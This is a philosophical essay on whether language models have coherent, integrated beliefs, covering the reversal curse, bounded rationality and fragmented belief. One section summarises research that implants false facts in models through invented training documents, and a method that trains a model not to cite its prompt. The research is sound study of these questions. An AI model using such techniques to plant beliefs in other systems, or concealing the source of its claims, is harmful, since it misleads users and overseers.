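In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that this was a general problem. A language model that learned "A is B" in training often could not produce A when given B. "A is B" and "B is A" are logically equivalent, so anyone who believes one would seem bound to believe the other. The finding therefore bears on integration, the degree to which a belief connects with others, so that the believer draws its consequences and can use it across subjects and tasks.

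Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what text GPT-4 learned from, so Berglund and colleagues also ran an experiment with invented people, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. They trained GPT-3 on 30 wordings of each fact. For some of these people, the description always came before the name. Given the description, the model then produced the name 96.7% of the time, but given the name, it produced the description only 0.1% of the time. For others, the name always came first, and the model scored 50% in that order and 0% in the other.

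In the second group, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name. Training it on other facts in both orders did not help, and neither did a larger dataset. When the researchers put "A is B" in the prompt and asked for the reverse, almost every version of GPT-3 got every question right. So the models could infer the reverse of a fact in the prompt, but training on a fact did not lead them to infer its reverse.

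*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) attributes this to how models are trained. When a model that predicts text from left to right trains on "A is B", it learns to make B more likely after A, but it isn't directly rewarded for making A more likely after B.

The GPT-4 results are weaker evidence. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. When they gave it those parents' names and asked for the celebrity child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each. GPT-4's developers may have trained it to avoid questions about private individuals, which would lower the second figure.

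### Is the reversal curse still a problem?

Researchers soon found ways to reduce the reversal curse. The simplest is to train models on the missing direction too. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text running both forwards and backwards, while keeping chosen parts such as names intact.

A stranger remedy adds no reversed facts to the training data. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead added empty statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice". A model with a billion adjustable settings then got 50% of reversed questions right, up from almost none. They also proved why this can work in a very simple model. Training tends towards the simplest settings that fit the data. If the data contain only "Alice's husband is Bob", those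 settings leave every possible wife of Bob equally likely. If the model must also map each name to itself, the simplest settings include the reverse links, from husband to wife.

Another approach hides words in a passage and trains the model to fill them in using the text on both sides. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, confirmed that this raises reversal scores. On invented celebrities, one such method reached 86.4% and another 45%, while ordinary training stayed near zero. But when the researchers never hid A, so the model never had to predict it, the reversal score fell to 0%. Inside the models, "A is B" and "B is A" produced activity that was little or no more alike than the activity for unrelated facts. The models seem to have stored two records instead of one fact readable in either direction. The analysis covered small models and could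 detect only simple relationships, so a more complicated link between the records might exist.

For facts in ordinary text, the gap in leading models is now much smaller. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers first checked that a model had stored a fact by showing it the original passage up to the missing words. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 could recall 82.9% when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when it reversed that order. Letting the model reason before answering cut the gap from 9 percentage points to 2. Well-known facts usually appear online in both orders, so these results don't show that newer models have overcome the reversal curse.

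Calderon and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice versions, in which reversed questions were no harder than the others. They conclude that models link the two items in both directions but have trouble retrieving the link. This may not follow. Suppose the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and the options include Oasis. A model that can recall the Boardwalk when given Oasis, but not Oasis when given the Boardwalk, can still answer by checking each band in turn. Reasoning before answering could similarly help by producing candidates to check.

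### Recall in people

People have a milder version of the problem. Most recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, and Berglund and colleagues cite several experiments in which people found backward recall harder. In one, by Li and Lewandowsky, changing the visual and spatial features of the material affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests the two depend on different processes.

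But these experiments mostly test memory for lists, such as strings of digits, rather than memory for facts. Vocabulary is a better comparison. Someone who learns French by reading may know at once that *hérisson* means "hedgehog" but be unable to produce the French word when they need it. Calderon and colleagues suggest another parallel, the tip-of-the-tongue state, where a person is sure they know a name but retrieves it only after some effort.

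Testing people right after they learn a fact would overstate how well they can reverse it. Anyone who has just heard that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* can say who composed it, but they still have the sentence in mind. Even GPT-3 did this almost perfectly when the sentence was in its prompt. A fair experiment would teach people dozens of invented facts in one order and test them in the other order weeks later. They would probably do worse in reverse, but it is hard to believe they would score zero, and Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect that stark. The parity argument therefore helps somewhat to defend GPT-5, whose recall is somewhat worse in reverse, but does very little to defend a model that cannot reverse anything it has learned.

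### Why nobody believes everything that follows

The standard models of belief in logic require far more than reversing a sentence. They represent a person's beliefs as the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things might be, that those beliefs leave open. The person believes a claim if it is true in all of those worlds. Suppose Ana believes that today is Tuesday and that the museum closes on Tuesdays. The museum is closed today in every world her beliefs leave open, so according to the model she believes it is closed, even if she hasn't made the connection and is on her way there.

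The same reasoning applies to every consequence of her beliefs, however long the proof. A person's beliefs are deductively closed if she believes everything that follows from them. Someone with deductively closed beliefs also believes every logical truth, and is called logically omniscient. If people were like this, anyone who knew the rules of chess would already know whether White can force a win.

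No real believer could come close to perfect logic. One way to check whether a set of beliefs is consistent is to write out a truth table, which has a row for every combination of true and false. Three independent claims need 8 rows, and each further claim doubles the number, so 138 claims need 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Even if a computer could check each row in the time light takes to cross a proton, roughly 6 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds, the whole table would take over 60 billion years, more than four times the age of the universe. A person has far more than 138 beliefs. Faster methods exist and often work well, but no known method is fast in every case.

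### How much inference is enough?

Christopher Cherniak (1983) argued that theories of belief should take such limits seriously, including the limits of human memory. *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality* (Hooker, 1994) sums up the basic idea that traditional theories of rationality describe ideals finite agents cannot reach. Cherniak instead proposed a condition of minimal rationality, under which someone with a given set of beliefs and desires must take some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that seem appropriate in light of them. They must likewise make some, but not necessarily all, of the inferences that seem appropriate.

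"Some" is vague, and a very weak reading would make the condition useless. If Ana's belief about the museum might or might not lead her to any particular conclusion, we can't use it to predict what she will do. Daniel Hoek, in a chapter of *Unstructured Content* (edited by van Elswyk, Kirk-Giannini and colleagues), summarises Cherniak's view more definitely, saying that believers see the direct consequences of what they believe, avoid blatant inconsistencies, and make easy inferences when they need them. On this reading, when Ana is deciding whether to go to the museum, she should realise that it is closed, but she need not work out anything about chess.

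Donald Davidson set a stricter requirement. He argued that we can make sense of a person's words and actions only by assuming that their beliefs are largely true and consistent by our own standards. If we could not find such a pattern, we would have no reason to think they had beliefs. This leaves room for individual mistakes, so failing to reverse a few facts would not rule out having beliefs. But it makes the interpreter's standards part of the test, which is a problem if the system makes unfamiliar mistakes.

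Dennett, as an interpretationist, was interested in what makes behaviour predictable. In his early work he assumed that a rational agent believes whatever follows from its other beliefs, though he did not think that real creatures live up to this. The assumption is useful when it gives good predictions, but it often gave bad ones for GPT-4 in 2023. Someone who attributed to GPT-4 the belief that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, along with its consequences, would have expected it to answer when asked who her son is. Its answers were easier to predict from the clumsier description that it could name the mother when given the son. Cherniak's condition can accommodate this case only if we allow that the inference was not easy for GPT-4.

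Robert Stalnaker defended the possible-worlds account of belief, so he had to explain why deduction ever seems to teach us anything. Part of his answer was that a person can hold separate bodies of belief and learn something by bringing them together. In mathematics, people may be learning which truth a sentence expresses. On his account, "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" and "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne" express the same belief, because they are true in the same worlds. A model that can answer "What did Uriah Hawthorne compose?" but not "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?", or the reverse, therefore has information that it can use for one purpose but not another, rather than lacking a second belief.

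That description fits a person with a name on the tip of their tongue. It fits the models that Coda-Forno and colleagues examined less well, because they seem to have stored the two directions separately. A representationalist could reasonably say that those models have two beliefs and that GPT-3 had one.

### Short inferences that people get wrong

Perhaps people fall short of the ideal only when the reasoning is long. But the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird and others have found very short problems on which people confidently go wrong. Here is one, with two premises:

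- She is quiet and clever, or tall and athletic.
- She is quiet.

Many people conclude that she is clever. That does not follow, since she could be quiet, tall and athletic but not clever. Such errors are called illusory inferences because the conclusion seems plainly right.

Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, describe a similar problem about cards. The first premise is that either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or else John has a queen and some other player has a jack. The second is that Sally has a king. When asked whether it follows that Mary has an ace, about 60% of people say yes, although Sally's king is compatible with both possibilities. According to the theory the paper uses, people treat the first premise as a question with two possible answers and the second as a clue, then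 keep the answer that matches the clue and discard the other. This is usually efficient, but it can discard a possibility that nothing has ruled out.

Richardson and colleagues used the theory to generate 383 new problems on which it predicts a fallacy, and gave them to 38 models. A typical problem described an alchemist's substances and asked what, if anything, followed. The average score was 40.6%, and models that ranked higher in users' votes were no better at avoiding errors. But their errors were more likely to be the ones the theory predicts for people. Reversing the order of the premises, which can also help people, corrected between 20% and 88% of these fallacies, depending on the model.

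So stronger models' mistakes do look somewhat more human, though the evidence is modest. The correlation was only 0.36, and no people attempted these 383 problems, so "human" here means "predicted by a theory of human reasoning". Such fallacies made up a larger share of the errors in higher-ranked models, but their number did not clearly rise. The models date from early 2025 or before, and those that could reason at length had a fairly tight limit on how much they could write.

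The human result matters more for the question of belief. The card players' premises are on the page, so forgetting can't explain the mistakes, and the reasoning takes one step. Most people still get it wrong, so a test that required believers to get every short inference right would exclude them.

### Does a belief reach its neighbours?

Researchers have also tested integration in models by checking whether a model that gets a fact right also gets related facts right. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, began with 995 questions that a model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%, so a model can give the same answer every time and still change it when the context is misleading.

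They then built a set of 2,000 facts, each with about eight neighbours, such as its preconditions and implications. A fact's score is the share of correct answers on the fact itself, multiplied by the geometric mean of the shares for its neighbours, which a low share pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. For example, if a model always gets the main fact right but gets two neighbours right 90% and 40% of the time, the score is 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Among facts that the models had always answered correctly, accuracy fell less for those with high scores. In one model that reasons before answering, misleading peers lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points for the highest-scoring third or so of facts, and by 22.6 for the lowest.

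Connected facts do seem sturdier, but the score measures knowledge of a subject as much as integration. A model with false but consistent beliefs about neighbouring facts would score zero. People also believe plenty of isolated facts. Someone who knows that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso, and nothing else about the country, still believes it, even if they might be easy to talk out of it.

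A more direct test is to change a fact and see what else changes. If an edit gives someone a new mother, the model should also give that woman a new child, but its answer about the capital of France should stay the same. The RippleEdits benchmark checks six such things, including whether logical consequences update, whether the new fact holds under the subject's other names, and whether unrelated facts survive. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), models that had accepted an edit got the logical consequences right 33% of the time in one model family and 50% in another. Those figures rest on only nine and eight edited facts, so they are little more than an illustration. Edits can also change facts they shouldn't. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) points out that such benchmarks usually test facts one or two steps from the edited one, while the side effects can reach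 quite different subjects.

In *Believe It or Not*, the most thorough study of this kind, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false facts in a model from Meta, one at a time. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They then gave the model tasks that never mentioned the claim, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

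Directly editing the model's settings did not get it to use a false fact in related tasks. Putting a persuasive description of the fact in the prompt worked well on those tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. Training the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that took the claim for granted worked best. The model then used most of the false facts in related tasks and defended them in debate. It held blatant falsehoods less firmly. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but spotted the mistake when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

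The model may have learned some of these consequences directly from the documents instead of inferring them, because the documents described a whole world in which the claim was true, including some of its implications. The more varied the documents were, the more widely the model applied the fact.

Drawing consequences from a claim is also not enough for belief. Someone reading a detective novel works out who could have reached the library by midnight without believing that there was a murder. Likewise, a model can draw consequences from a claim it is only supposing. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to distinguish belief from supposition by checking whether the model presented the claim as its own knowledge. An ordinary model often went along with a false fact in its prompt, but nearly always said where the fact came from. It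 met their standard only 9% of the time on simple questions. After training on documents covering 10,000 other false facts, with the relevant fact stated at the start of each document, it met the standard 86% of the time for facts it had not seen in training.

When challenged, the trained models gave up these beliefs, if that is what they were, more easily than beliefs that training had implanted one at a time. Sutradhar and Roger also tried rewarding the model for not citing its prompt, but they acknowledge that this makes the measure harder to trust, since it could teach a model not to mention its source. They therefore examined the models' internal activity. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared there when the original model processed these facts, but hardly appeared in the trained models, which is some evidence that the trained models were no longer only pretending to believe them.

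### Being subject to a norm and meeting it

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a toaster to separate two ways of not being rational. A toaster is arational because the norms of rationality do not apply to it, so none of these failures would count against it. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, because the norms apply and the person fails to meet them. Incoherent answers from a model could be a sign of either.

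They argue that the norms for a system's inner states depend on what those states are for. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, but there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is a head chef. In a model trained only to predict text, the states' function is to predict text, so a false representation that does this well is not defective. On this view, such a model has no beliefs and need not be coherent. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give the same states a new function and make them beliefs. Training on text chosen for its truth, or connecting the model to a camera, might also do this.

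Aiming for true beliefs means aiming for coherent ones, because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true and incoherent credences are less accurate than they need to be. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't. If the penalty for each credence is its squared distance from the truth, as in the payments for forecasts, the total is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would total 0.50 in either case, so the incoherent pair is certain to do worse.

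Hofweber and colleagues argue that because a model has usually learned from text full of contradictions, an incoherent answer might show either that it is failing to be rational or that it is succeeding at matching its training data. People, they say, do not face this conflict because they learn from a world that contains no contradictions. This contrast is doubtful, since people get most of their facts from other people, who disagree. A model can also predict the next sentence of both an astronomer and a flat-earther without contradicting itself, much as a historian can describe both sides of a war. To match incoherent text, a model has to keep track of who says what, and a coherent believer can do that.

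The distinction still helps with the parity argument. People who make mistakes about Mary's ace fail to meet a norm, and only a system to which the norm applies can fail in that way. A model can make errors that look the same without failing to meet the norm, because the norm may not apply to it. Whether the norm applies depends on the aims the model's training gave it, and raters who reward answers for truthfulness can only reward answers they believe are true.

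### Obvious to whom?

Cherniak's condition requires easy inferences, and logic alone does not determine which those are. Most people get "Mary has an ace" wrong and find "B is A" trivial, though each is one step from its premises. Some fallacies disappear when two premises are swapped, even though their order makes no logical difference. Familiarity also matters. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Pro could directly recall 84.6% of the facts it had stored from popular Wikipedia pages, but only 63.3% of those from little-read ones. Rewording a question made no significant difference to any model they tested, but reversing it often did.

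Judging ease by human intuition would be anthropocentric bias, because we would excuse people for missing Mary's ace and fault a model for missing Tom Cruise. It would be fairer to measure ease separately for each system, by checking which inferences it makes reliably when the premises are in front of it. If it can make an inference then, but fails to make it from memory when it needs the conclusion and has time to think, that failure counts against integration. The card problem is not easy for most people by this standard, so getting it wrong doesn't count against their beliefs. GPT-3 could easily reverse a fact that was in front of it, so its failure to do so from memory does count. Given time to reason, GPT-5 has nearly closed the gap for the facts that Calderon and colleagues tested.

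A phone book would pass this test too, because no inferences are easy for it and so there are none it could miss. The test therefore needs Cherniak's "some" as a minimum, so that a believer must find a fair number of inferences easy and actually make them. We could roughly estimate how many by testing people in the same two ways, first with the premises on the page and later from memory.

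## Lewis's map of Princeton: contradictory beliefs kept apart

People can also hold beliefs that contradict each other without noticing. The philosopher David Lewis gave himself as an example in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel.

The word "roughly" does not save him, because he says he means "to within 20 degrees". If the street is within 20 degrees of east-west and the railway within 20 degrees of north-south, the angle between them is at least 90 − 20 − 20 = 50 degrees. If they are roughly parallel, it is at most 20. No town could fit all three beliefs. (Lewis later concluded that both run roughly northeast-southwest, so only the third belief was right.)

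In classical logic this ought to be a disaster, because a contradiction implies every sentence whatever:

1. The street and the railway are roughly parallel. (This is the third belief.)
2. They are not roughly parallel. (This follows from the first two beliefs.)
3. Either they are roughly parallel or the Moon is made of cheese. (This follows from step 1, since an "or" sentence is true if either part is.)
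4. The Moon is made of cheese. (This follows from steps 2 and 3.)

Some logicians reject the last step because they hold that a sentence can be both true and false, in which case steps 2 and 3 could be true and step 4 false. Lewis was certain that no sentence is both, though he admitted he had no argument that would persuade people who doubted it. His solution keeps classical logic and divides up the beliefs.

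### Two maps of one town

Lewis proposed that his beliefs came in overlapping fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. One fragment contained the belief about the street's direction, another contained the belief about the railway's, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Step 2 of the argument about the Moon requires the first two beliefs together, but no fragment contained both, so the argument was blocked there. Within each fragment, he could use classical logic without restriction.

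Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes how such a person might behave. When this imaginary Lewis is asked which way is north, he points at right angles to Nassau Street if he is on the street, but along the track if he is on the train. To get from the street to the track or back, he always walks at right angles to both.

| Where Lewis is | Direction of Nassau Street | Direction of the railway | Are they parallel? |
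|---|---|---|---|
| On Nassau Street | East-west | East-west | Yes |
| On the train | North-south | North-south | Yes |

Egan argues that Lewis acts like someone with one sensible map in some places and a different sensible map in others. Egan therefore objects to giving Lewis a single, inconsistent set of beliefs. Lewis does not act like someone who thinks Princeton is geometrically impossible, and it is unclear how such a person would act. Egan borrows an image from the philosopher Seth Yalcin, in which belief is an atlas and people choose a page to steer by.

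On Lewis's account, a person believes whatever is true according to at least one fragment. Lewis therefore believed each of the three sentences but not all three joined by "and". Under Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence requirement, a representation of truth should extend to such combinations. Lewis's beliefs did not, yet it would be strange to deny that he had them. He would also have been awkward to test, because asking him about the combined sentence would probably have made him bring the two fragments together, and he reports that his beliefs changed as soon as he did so.

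### Information for one task and not another

Fragments can also explain things other than contradictions. Stalnaker used them to explain how deduction can teach us anything, and he described a shrewd chess player who cannot put his strategy into words. In Egan's version, the player makes excellent moves while sincerely giving his housemates terrible advice. Because he does both at once, which beliefs guide him must depend on the task as well as the time and place.

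Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, build their theory around tasks. They compare an ordinary phone book with a reverse one, sorted by number. Both contain the same listings, but only the second is useful to someone who has a number and wants a name. Human memory can be like this. Their character Jack, asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, answers at once that she lives in 23-H, but he struggles when asked who lives in 23-H. Most readers may have similar trouble thinking of an English word that ends in "mt", even though they can spell "dreamt".

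Elga and Rayo describe such people with an access table, which lists situations and the information available to the person in each. The table is most useful for people with contradictory beliefs. Suppose a witness to a crime confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups, but helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard. A second witness does the reverse. "Confused about the beard" and "believes he had a beard and believes he didn't" describe both witnesses equally well. To predict what each witness will do, we need a description that includes the task.

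Elga and Rayo disagree with Lewis about when someone with such a table believes a claim. They would say that a person believes it if the table predicts enough of the behaviour we normally expect from someone with that belief. Access in a single situation is not enough. This dispositionalist standard leaves open how much of that behaviour the table must predict. On Lewis's rule both witnesses have contradictory beliefs, while on Elga and Rayo's they may have no definite belief about the beard.

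### Does a fragment explain anything?

In *Against fragmentation*, Norby argues that fragments only redescribe the behaviour they are supposed to explain. According to the theory, someone who believes a claim will act as if it is true whenever the fragment containing it is active. But calling a fragment active just means that its beliefs are guiding what the person does. So the theory is only that people act as if a claim is true when they act as if it is true.

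A weaker version is that believers act on their beliefs in at least some circumstances. Norby replies that this is also true of people who merely go along with a claim. If a friend says, "The man with the gold tooth stole my hat", a listener who knows that the tooth isn't gold may leave the mistake uncorrected and also talk about "the man with the gold tooth".

This second objection seems answerable. If the friend stops to ask whether the tooth is really gold, the listener will say no, but if someone had asked Lewis on the train whether the railway really ran north-south, he would have said yes. The two cases therefore differ in behaviour, which is where Norby thinks the difference should appear.

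The charge of triviality is harder to dismiss. An access table with a separate row for every action would explain nothing. Elga and Rayo reply that the situations in a table must be narrow enough to capture what the person does and broad enough to give a reasonably systematic description. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, go further and treat fragments as real, separate stores in memory. They cite conditioning experiments in which a dog learns in one room that a bell means food, then unlearns it in a second room, where the bell rings and no food comes. Back in the first room, the bell makes the dog salivate again. The effect also occurs in people, and can survive as many as 160 rounds of unlearning. Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that there were several copies of the association and that unlearning reached only some of them. This is some evidence for separate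 stores, but a conditioned response to a bell is very different from a belief about the layout of Princeton.

Norby's best point is about how cues bring memories to mind. The letters "Sal" may be enough to remind someone that Oregon's capital is Salem. A picture of an octopus can bring back facts about octopuses but none about spiders, even though the same memory system handles both. If each belief responds to its own cues in this way, then beliefs don't become active in groups, and "fragment" is only a name for whichever beliefs are active at the time.

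We can test whether it is useful to attribute a fragment of belief to Lewis. On Nassau Street, Lewis, as Egan describes him, would point at right angles to the street if asked which way is north. If he also expects the sun to set at the end of the street and thinks that Ottawa lies off to one side, one map predicts all three answers, and it is useful to say that he has a fragment containing that map. If his answers vary independently, we might as well just list them.

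### The sentence on which the two maps conflict

Logic can help a tester decide what to ask. The logician William Craig proved the interpolation theorem for first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". According to the theorem, whenever one statement implies another, there is a third that follows from the first, implies the second, and uses only the vocabulary the first two share.

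van Benthem (2025), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, gives an equivalent version for bodies of belief. Suppose that two of them, *T*₁ and *T*₂, cannot both be true. Then *T*₁ implies that *T*₂ is false. By Craig's theorem there is a sentence *α*, in their shared vocabulary, such that *T*₁ implies *α* and *α* implies that *T*₂ is false. It follows that *T*₂ implies not-*α*. So two fragments that contradict each other must conflict over at least one particular sentence that both have the words for.

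In Lewis's case, with some elementary geometry added to both fragments, the sentence is "The railway runs closer to east-west than to north-south". In the Nassau Street fragment, the street is within 20 degrees of east-west and the railway is within 20 degrees of the street, so the railway is within 40 degrees of east-west and the sentence follows. In the train fragment, the railway is within 20 degrees of north-south, so the sentence's negation follows. The same sentence about Nassau Street would also work.

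A tester who suspects that someone has two maps should ask about that sentence in both places. But the theorem guarantees only that such a sentence exists. It may be long and strange, and the person may never have considered it, since nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs.

### Scientific and intuitive theories in one head

Many people seem to have conflicting accounts of the natural world. Children form theories about matter, life and motion, and later learn scientific theories that contradict them. In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) investigated whether the new theory replaces the old one or only suppresses it. They asked undergraduates to judge as quickly as possible whether statements were true. Some statements were true on both theories or false on both, and others were true on one and false on the other. According to Scientific American,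 150 students judged 200 statements from fields including astronomy, genetics and evolution.

People were slower and less accurate when the theories conflicted. For example, Shtulman and Young report in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* that "bubbles have weight" is harder to verify than "bricks have weight". Expertise does not remove the problem. Biologists under time pressure fell back on the idea that plants are not alive, and physical scientists accepted statements such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe", according to studies cited in *The effect of abstract versus concrete framing on judgments*. *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding* reports that people with Alzheimer's disease make the same mistakes about what is alive even without time pressure, and that they define life in terms of movement.

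So the old theory apparently survives, but it is less clear that people still believe it. A student who takes a little longer to agree that bubbles have weight still agrees, and would presumably bet on it. The delay could come from a lingering association. The Alzheimer's patients are better evidence of belief, because they state the intuitive theory as their own view without being rushed.

The delays also fit badly with a version of fragmentation in which the situation selects one theory and switches off the other, because the student would then have nothing to hesitate over. Hesitation suggests that both theories are active at once. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, makes a related objection to fragmentation, arguing that people sometimes reason with conflicting sets of beliefs together, and are right to. Johnston's example is someone giving up smoking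 for the fourth time. Their record suggests that they will fail, but they have also resolved to succeed, and planning sensibly means taking both into account.

### The same fact learned twice

Language models can store the same subject several times. Howe and Wingate (2026) created an extreme case of this in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*. They encoded ordinary English text in up to eight codes, giving every word a different number in each code. The codes had the same grammar and subject matter, so a model could in principle learn English once and use it for all of them.

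The models mostly failed to do so. One with 42 million adjustable settings needed five times as many training steps to reach a given level of performance when the text came in eight codes. The models' best performance was also worse, apparently because the duplicates used up their capacity. The disadvantage disappeared when Howe and Wingate started each word off with the same internal values in every code, so a solution existed that ordinary training did not find.

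When they added passages that appeared first in one code and then in another, the models quickly learned to translate almost perfectly. Most surprisingly, for most numbers of codes this did nothing to merge what the models had learned. It did help with eight codes, but in a model with about a billion settings, it helped only when translations made up half the training text.

The interpolation theorem implies that two consistent sets of sentences with no words in common cannot contradict each other, unless they disagree about how many things exist. Adding a translation between their vocabularies makes a contradiction possible. A model that can translate between its records without merging them can therefore contradict itself, much as Lewis could.

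These models were small, and the codes were designed to be a worst case. Real languages share names, numbers and many words, which should help models connect them. But Howe and Wingate found that small models in the early stages of training on several real languages also kept them almost entirely separate. They also cite 2025 work by Goldman and colleagues, in which leading models that answered without reasoning first consistently failed to recall a fact in one language if it appeared on Wikipedia only in another.

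Two stored copies of a fact may agree, but they will contradict each other if a correction reaches only one of them. If Bendaña and Mandelbaum are right, human memory has the same weakness, so duplicate storage is a poor reason to deny that a model has beliefs.

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes a more general idea, the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. Freeborn counts a system as understanding something if it has an internal model that captures real regularities and supports reliable predictions. Neural networks, the family of programs that includes language models, often meet this standard. But their understanding tends to consist of many pieces that each work locally, without a few general principles to unite them. In one demonstration, a small network learned the shape of a smooth landscape by fitting together flat patches.

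The hypothesis would explain why the same system can do remarkable things and then fail at something easy. Freeborn discusses neural networks in general, and sets language models aside as needing separate treatment. Freeborn also measures the networks against an ideal of scientific understanding, a high standard that a biologist doesn't meet either if they hesitate over whether plants are alive.

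### Would a brain pass the uniformity test?

Models have most clearly struggled with the test of uniformity, which requires that truth be represented in the same way across subjects. Norby cites research showing that memories about animals and memories about tools depend on separate systems in the brain. This doesn't show that people would fail the test, because separate systems could still mark truth in the same way.

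Researchers could look for such a mark with brain imaging. *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics* describes a suitable task, in which physicists pressed a button to judge 128 statements correct or incorrect. Half the statements were about physics and the rest about biology, and half of the 128 were true. A researcher could train a classifier on scans from the physics statements and test it on scans from the biology statements, as others have done with probes.

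A success would be hard to interpret because the classifier might have found a pattern for pressing a particular button, which swapping the buttons could rule out, or a pattern for feeling confident, which is harder to separate from belief. A failure would not prove much either. This kind of scan tracks blood flow through small blocks of tissue, each containing many nerve cells, so it could easily miss a common code. It also records people while they are judging, but people hold most of their beliefs without currently thinking about them. A probe can read every number inside a model, so uniformity can be tested much more strictly in models than it currently can in people.

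Even if a probe clearly failed to work across subjects, that might not matter. Schwarz points out in *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)* that, at least for an interpretationist, storing beliefs in different parts of the brain does not make them fragmented unless the division shows in behaviour. Suppose someone's brain marked truths about physics and biology differently, but they easily combined the two when explaining how birds fly. By an interpretationist's standard, their beliefs would be unified. Testing whether a model can combine what it knows about two subjects would therefore be more informative than testing whether one probe works on both.

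### One believer or several?

Lewis was plainly one person with two maps. But Egan notes that it is hard to say how fragmented an agent can be and still be one agent, and that one can imagine a body controlled by one agent during the day and another at night. This problem already arises in practice with language models, because at least three things could count as the believer. The first is the trained model, the fixed collection of settings that may be running thousands of conversations at once. The second is a single conversation, in which those settings work on one particular text. The third is a persona, a character the model plays, such as the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be or a flat-earther a user has requested.

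A contradiction between two conversations is evidence of incoherence only if the same believer is in both. Filbry and colleagues found that the probabilities models gave often broke the rules of probability when each question came in a separate conversation. This means the trained model was incoherent if it is the believer. But if each conversation is a separate believer, the result is no more a sign of incoherence than a disagreement between two weather forecasters.

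Treating each conversation as a separate believer would clear models of many charges of contradiction, but the same move would clear Lewis by dividing him into two consistent people. Taken to its limit, it would give every answer its own believer, and none of them could ever be caught in a contradiction, which is Norby's triviality problem again. It also would not explain why these believers agree about nearly everything, when the obvious explanation is that they share the same settings.

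One possible condition, though too strict for people, is that two fragments belong to one believer only if they can be compared, so that a conflict between them can be noticed and corrected. Lewis did eventually compare his. Two conversations with a language model usually can't be compared, unless the developer provides a memory that carries over or someone pastes one into the other. But someone with severe amnesia may also say one thing on Monday and the opposite on Tuesday, with no chance of noticing, and is still one person with a lifetime of earlier beliefs.

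The amnesia case suggests sorting beliefs by where they came from. If a model says in one conversation that Australia's capital is Canberra and in another that it is Sydney, both answers draw on what it learned in training, so the contradiction is an incoherence in the trained model. But if one user tells the model that a meeting is on Tuesday and another tells it that the same meeting is on Wednesday, each belief belongs to its own conversation, and the contradiction doesn't make the model incoherent.

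When a model plays a flat-earther on request, its answers do not count against the trained model if it goes back to saying that the Earth is round when asked to drop the part. The listener with the hat story would do the same. If a model had no settled answer to go back to, its personas might be the only believers, and we would have to test each one separately.

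## Opinions on a law that did not exist: answers made up when the question is asked

Lewis gave conflicting answers in different places, but each came from a map in his head. Some answers have no such source. In a survey that appeared in 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law the researchers had invented. According to Smith's review *Nonattitudes* (1981), 33% of the sample took a side.

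When interviewers first gave some people the chance to say they had no opinion, the share who took a side fell to about one in ten, as Sturgis and Smith (2010) report in *Fictitious issues revisited*. Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) later tried three invented issues and concluded in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* that people answer largely because of how interviewers ask the question and handle a "don't know". Many of the third who originally took a side were therefore probably just being cooperative.

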